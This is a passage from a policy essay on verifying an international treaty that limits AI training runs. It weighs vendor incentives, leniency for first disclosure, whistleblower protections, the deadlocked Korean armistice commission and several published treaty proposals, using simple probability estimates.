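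It does much less against a joint exemption. If A runs a forbidden military job and records it faithfully, all three sets of commitments will match and the violation will go unnoticed. Someone still has to test the underlying data against the treaty's rules, and if A and B control that step, they can skip it. Members could require the tests to run automatically as well, though A and B might then insist on choosing which sites the tests cover.

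False alarms are another problem. Suppose the systems check each of 30 data centres once a day and produce a mismatch by accident once in 10,000 checks, or about 1.1 times a year. If a real falsification happens once a decade, only about one alert in twelve is genuine, and governments may learn to ignore them. Automatic alerts would also publicise violations that no one can reverse, and that publicity can encourage other states to cheat.

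### Vendors who answer to a party that would lose

In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a system that stopped the plants they audited from choosing and paying them. A treaty could similarly have the verifying side appoint and pay the vendor, which would remove the host's main source of influence over the vendor.

Who should appoint and pay the vendor depends on the violation it is checking for. A and B would lose if the host falsified its logs, so they can reasonably appoint the vendor that checks the host. If they also jointly appoint the vendor for their own data centres, it will share their incentive to overlook a joint exemption, so the coalition should appoint the vendor at those sites.

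A vendor also needs enough work to survive without selling other things to the host. Harack and colleagues expect a new facility might need the verifier's inspectors intensively at first, and later only for equipment changes and challenge or random inspections. This schedule limits how much inspectors learn, but it makes their income irregular. A retainer from the treaty body would be safer than leaving them to find other customers.

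If B pays the vendor, A can claim that B bought the findings, even when they are correct. Having both sides keep sealed copies of the original readings would help settle such disputes.

### Leniency for the first to disclose

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, because the companies that know most about a cartel profit from it. Under a policy it revised in 1993, the US Department of Justice does not criminally prosecute the first qualifying company to report its own cartel. The second company to report gets no such protection, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

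This fear could also undermine tolerance between A and B. With *δ* = 0.9, B values mutual silence at 20 and exposure at 12. If B comes to believe there is a one-in-ten chance each year that A will confess first, *δ* falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Silence is then worth only about 10.5, less than exposure, so B does better to report both programmes at once. Any penalty for being second would give B more reason to hurry.

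A company that confesses to price-fixing gives up the future profits from it, but a state could finish its forbidden model, confess, and secretly keep a copy. Leniency should cover only training runs that are still under way, or require strict monitoring of anything the confessing state has already built. Such monitoring makes confession less attractive.

Cartel members also receive leniency from an authority with no stake in the cartel. In a treaty run by A and B, the two powers would have to forgive each other, and neither could count on the other's promise of leniency. If they had agreed on a joint exemption, they might not offer leniency at all.

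The method suits companies better. Suppose the vendor in the earlier renewal example has already hidden a violation to protect its $20 million contract. At a 25 per cent chance of exposure, staying silent costs it an expected $25 million in fines and lost business. Confessing without leniency would cost the full $100 million and the contract, so the vendor stays quiet. If the $100 million is forgiven when it confesses, it loses only the $20 million contract and should come forward. A chip designer or data centre operator might make the same calculation, and each would have reason to hurry if leniency were available only once.

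### Whistleblowers who can choose where to report

Every large violation needs people to carry it out, so a whistleblower could expose any of the four. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 staff has an 18 per cent chance.

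Scher and colleagues' draft has unusually strong protections for whistleblowers. It would void any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against relatives, and require members to offer asylum and safe travel. It would also protect people who report to any treaty member, not just to the central body. An American engineer who learned of a joint exemption could take her evidence to Brazil and still claim protection, an option that the biologists who kept the true Soviet whaling records did not have.

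Enforcement is the weak point. If the United States punished the engineer, the treaty's governing council would have to decide whether that broke the rules, and the United States could veto the decision. She would also have to leave the country before handing over her evidence, or find a secure way to send it. The draft does not offer payment, because governments might see that as bribing their citizens to betray them.

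Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based methods too unreliable to verify a treaty on their own, but think states could set them up comparatively quickly. These methods are therefore most useful in a treaty's first years, before better verification devices are ready and automation reduces the number of people who would know about cheating.

### Leaks, false accusations and refusal to join

Letting more parties inspect creates more opportunities for leaks. Harack and colleagues warn that even harmless-looking data, such as time-stamped measurements, could help an enemy locate a military installation. A coalition can limit the risk by sending one joint team. If A already accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak from B's inspectors, adding five more national teams, each with the same chance of leaking, would raise the total risk to 26 per cent. Adding a single joint team with that chance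 would raise it to just under 10 per cent.

Some of the remedies also reward accusations, and some accusers will be dishonest. If violations occur in 5 per cent of cases, and the monitoring party reports 90 per cent of them but also wrongly accuses 10 per cent of innocent states, about 32 per cent of its accusations are true. If a reward doubles the rate of wrongful accusations without improving detection, the true share falls to about 19 per cent. Requiring accusers to submit signed readings would discourage made-up accusations, but it would also stop a state from making an accusation when its only evidence came from a spy.

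The great powers, A and B, may refuse all of this because they gain little from letting others watch them. A treaty that neither joins would miss most of the danger. But A and B may need the other countries' cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped alone, without enforcing the limits worldwide, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Several of the countries that A and B would need for this could ask for a layer of their own in exchange.

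Their leverage is limited because some rely on American military protection and would hesitate to press the demand. They could accept less, such as delayed power totals. Harack and colleagues list such delays among the terms states could bargain over to ease security concerns. Totals delayed by a few weeks might still reveal a months-long run while it was under way, but totals delayed by a year would reveal it only after A or B had a finished model.

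### Deadlock on the neutral commission in Korea

Adding parties can also add vetoes. Suppose five coalition members have seen evidence of a joint exemption, and A and B have a 40 per cent chance of pressuring each one into silence. If any member may publish alone, all five stay silent only about 1 per cent of the time. If all five must agree before publishing, at least one will block the report 92 per cent of the time. These figures optimistically assume that the pressure on each member is unrelated, but the two rules would still differ greatly without that assumption.

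Korea had a commission of this kind after the armistice of 27 July 1953. The armistice banned both sides from reinforcing their troops and weapons, although they could replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was supposed to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces had not fought in the war. Each inspection team had four officers, two from each side's nominees.

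In October 1953, the United Nations Command asked the commission to inspect an airfield at Uiju, where it believed North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send a team, then disputed the wording of the request. When inspectors finally arrived, they found no transport containers. The Swiss member wanted to know whether the planes at the base had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused to show him the flight records. Czechoslovakia proposed reporting that the planes had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, so the commission sent no report.

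An earlier complaint from the other side had ended the same way. In August, North Korea and China asked for an investigation of prisoner camps in the South, and the members could not agree on what the team had found.

The whaling observers kept quiet about violations, but members of the commission in Korea complained loudly. In February 1954, the Swedish representative asked whether inspectors could go north only when North Korea admitted a violation. His side had a motive to report violations and some evidence of them, but the commission had an even number of members and nobody to break a tie.

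The inspectors also lacked independent evidence. At Manpo, a railway station on the northern border, they could check trains only with two hours' notice and could not see original documents. Their results always matched North Korea's own figures exactly. Jonsson writes that from April 1954 the southern side also withheld original documents and restricted inspections, although Time reported when the inspections ended that the teams had "freely ranged South Korea".

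The United Nations Command suspended the inspections in June 1956. It complained that the North had filed only 162 reports on combat equipment, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had filed 1,969. But its commander had also wanted to escape the limits on new weapons since at least January 1955, and the deadlock gave the Command a respectable reason to do so. In June 1957 it suspended the ban on reinforcing arms as well.

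An AI treaty could reduce this danger by letting each inspector file a separate finding. Such a rule in Korea would have let Sweden and Switzerland put the refusal at Uiju on the official record, though North Korea would certainly have disputed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as the nuclear non-proliferation system can. The missing flight records would then have counted against North Korea without any vote on what they contained.

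### Who would hold the layers in current proposals

| Proposal | Who would hold the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China receive everything | Violations that both want to hide |
| Harack and colleagues | The inspected state and the verifier, perhaps with a third party's system | A verifier that prefers not to look |
| Baker and colleagues | Not assigned | Depends on who gets each layer |

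Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes furthest in naming who would control verification. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, governs the treaty by consensus. Each member can veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates verification, and that body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered.

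This arrangement is strong against a one-sided breakout. Each power sees a lot of the other's activity and has its own intelligence service to check the rest. China could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. But the draft also lets any member, including the United States, act alone on credible evidence without the Council's permission, using measures up to military strikes.

A smaller host would struggle to falsify its logs because both powers would see the data. The most likely exception is a host that one of the powers wants to protect. Any treaty member may request a challenge inspection, but that power can use its seat on the Council to block it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, which undermines random assignment.

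The draft offers much less protection if both powers exceed the limits. It requires any member that discovers a forbidden run to report it, but other members could not easily show that the United States had known about a Chinese run and ignored it. The technical body would have its own evidence, but the Council funds the body and can dismiss its director.

A joint military exemption might not violate the treaty. The technical body can authorise runs above the ceiling for activities its director considers safe, if neither power objects. Sensitive sites may also have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues want these sites to remain under verification and acknowledge that members may see the difference in treatment as unfair. But if the two powers abused these provisions, the other members would have little evidence to challenge them with.

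The draft's best answer to the risk of shared cheating is its premise that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign such a treaty only once their leaders understand this danger. A government that believed the premise would expect to lose from any forbidden training run, including its own, and would have good reason to expose a rival's. The paper also notes that some governments might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or military instability. Those governments could still see an advantage in exempting themselves, and the more of them sign, the more the treaty needs a party outside the Council to hold one of the verification layers.

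The secret tests in Harack and colleagues' design protect against a host that prepares its model to pass, but not against a verifier that writes an easy test because it would rather find nothing. A third party's monitoring system, which they offer as an option, would help with falsified logs. They also raise the possibility of neutral data centres in several jurisdictions. A coalition member that ran one of those centres might detect a joint exemption if the treaty explicitly gave it the right to choose some of the tests.

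Baker and colleagues' six layers could cover all four violations or only one, depending on who received them. Giving every layer to the United States and China would leave the same gaps as Scher and colleagues' draft does, even if the equipment worked perfectly.

MIRI published an informal summary of the draft in May 2026, and in July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter, 16-page version under the original title in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The 2025 text already allows the Council to add members and to share sensitive information with governments outside it. But the United States and China would decide which governments to admit and what to share with those outside, so a state that suspected both of cheating would need their consent to see the evidence.
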